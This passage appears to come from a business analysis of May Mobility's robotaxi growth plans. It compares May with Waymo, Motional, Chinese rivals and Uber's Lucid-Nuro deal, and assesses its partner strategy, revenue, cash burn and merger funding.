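Waymo is the best guide to how fast a well-funded company can grow. It opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public in October 2020. If each of its cars gives 20 rides a day, its 500,000 weekly rides in early 2026 would have required about 3,600 cars. By that estimate, Waymo took more than five years to build roughly a third of the fleet that May wants within four years of its first deliveries.

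Most of Waymo's growth came late, though, and its recent pace is encouraging for May Mobility. According to Insurance Journal, Uber had roughly 100 Waymo cars in Austin in May 2025 and about 200 by December, plus 100 in Atlanta. A fleet can therefore double in a city in seven months once the technology works and someone pays for the cars.

Demand for robotaxis can grow quickly in a new city, as it did in Dallas. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that the company welcomed nearly 150,000 riders there between February and early August, before it opened the service to everyone. Each rider presumably took at least one ride, which would mean Waymo gave about twice as many rides in Dallas alone as May gave in all its cities in a similar period.

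Motional, a self-driving company owned by Hyundai, is closer to May's position. It relaunched a service on Uber in Las Vegas in March 2026 with safety drivers, and Bloomberg Government's *Uber, Hyundai-Backed Motional Relaunch Robotaxi Service in Vegas* (2026) reported that the companies expected to remove them by the end of the year. *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Broderick, 2026) reported on 2 December that they had done so. Motional had already worked in Las Vegas, as May had in Arlington, but it removed its safety drivers when May had apparently not yet carried an Uber passenger in Arlington.

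Chinese companies are also competing for the worldwide part of May's plan. The Next Web reports that Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony AI and WeRide are growing in China and expanding abroad, often with cheaper hardware and lower running costs. WeRide's vehicles were already on Uber in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh by December 2025. American restrictions will protect May from most of this competition at home, but not in the Middle East or Southeast Asia, where a fleet buyer can compare a WeRide vehicle with an ID. Buzz that costs more to build.

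Uber has larger plans with other partners. Gil (2026), in *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi*, describes an agreement for at least 20,000 Lucid electric SUVs with driving software from the start-up Nuro, twice the size of May's whole plan. In June 2026 Uber expected to launch the service in the San Francisco Bay Area later that year and in Houston by mid-2027. Most of this plan has also yet to be carried out, but it begins earlier than May's, so the Lucids may already be in some of the best cities when May's first vans arrive.

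### Whether partners can make growth faster

The argument for May's approach is that partners can do much of the work at the same time. A company that owns its fleet must raise the money for every car and depot itself. May could sign agreements in ten cities, and each fleet partner could find land, hire staff and order vans without waiting for the others. Hotel chains and fast-food companies grow this way, often opening hundreds of sites a year that other people pay for.

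May has real partnerships, although the numbers attached to them are speculative. Lyft has put May's vans on its app in Atlanta. In June 2026, CaoCao announced a strategy that includes using its partnership with May to build a worldwide robotaxi network. Grab has invested in May and could help it enter Southeast Asia. May's software could also help it expand if it really needs less data for each new city, because partners cannot prepare a city for May.

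However, franchises grow quickly after the first few sites have made money, and May has not reached that point. It had about $10 million in revenue in 2025, according to Nordqvist, and used about $93 million in cash. Its gross margin was 27%, against a long-term target of up to 70%.

Most of the revenue also seems to have come from sources other than fares, probably contracts with cities and businesses. May's ride total rose by about 125,000 between November 2024 and May 2026. Even if all of those rides had taken place in 2025, $10 million would be $80 a ride, far more than passengers pay for a two-mile trip. A fleet partner could not conclude from that income that ride-hailing fares would pay for its vans.

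Partners can also leave or lose interest. Lyft, which works with May in Atlanta, began offering Waymo's cars in Nashville in September 2026 (Tamburin and Muller, 2026, *Lyft expands its Waymo robotaxi partnership in Nashville*). If Waymo can supply thousands of cars that already drive themselves, Lyft has little reason to wait for May. Partners are most useful to May in cities that its larger competitors have not reached, and there will be fewer such cities by 2028.

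However many partners it has, May must still prepare the software for each city, decide when the vans are safe without an operator, and run the autonomous service every day. A serious software fault would affect every partner at once. If regulators or May had to stop the vans, ten fleets would stop instead of one, and partners who had ordered more vans might cancel those orders.

A shortage of money could limit this work before a shortage of vans does. Nordqvist reports that the stock market merger could raise up to $337 million before costs. Investors have committed $120 million of that, and the other $217 million will shrink if shareholders take their money back. At the 2025 rate of spending, and ignoring any cash May already has, $120 million would last about 15 months and the full amount about three and a half years. If the merger closes at the end of 2026 and most shareholders withdraw,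 May could need new money by spring 2028, just as it is supposed to receive its first production vans.
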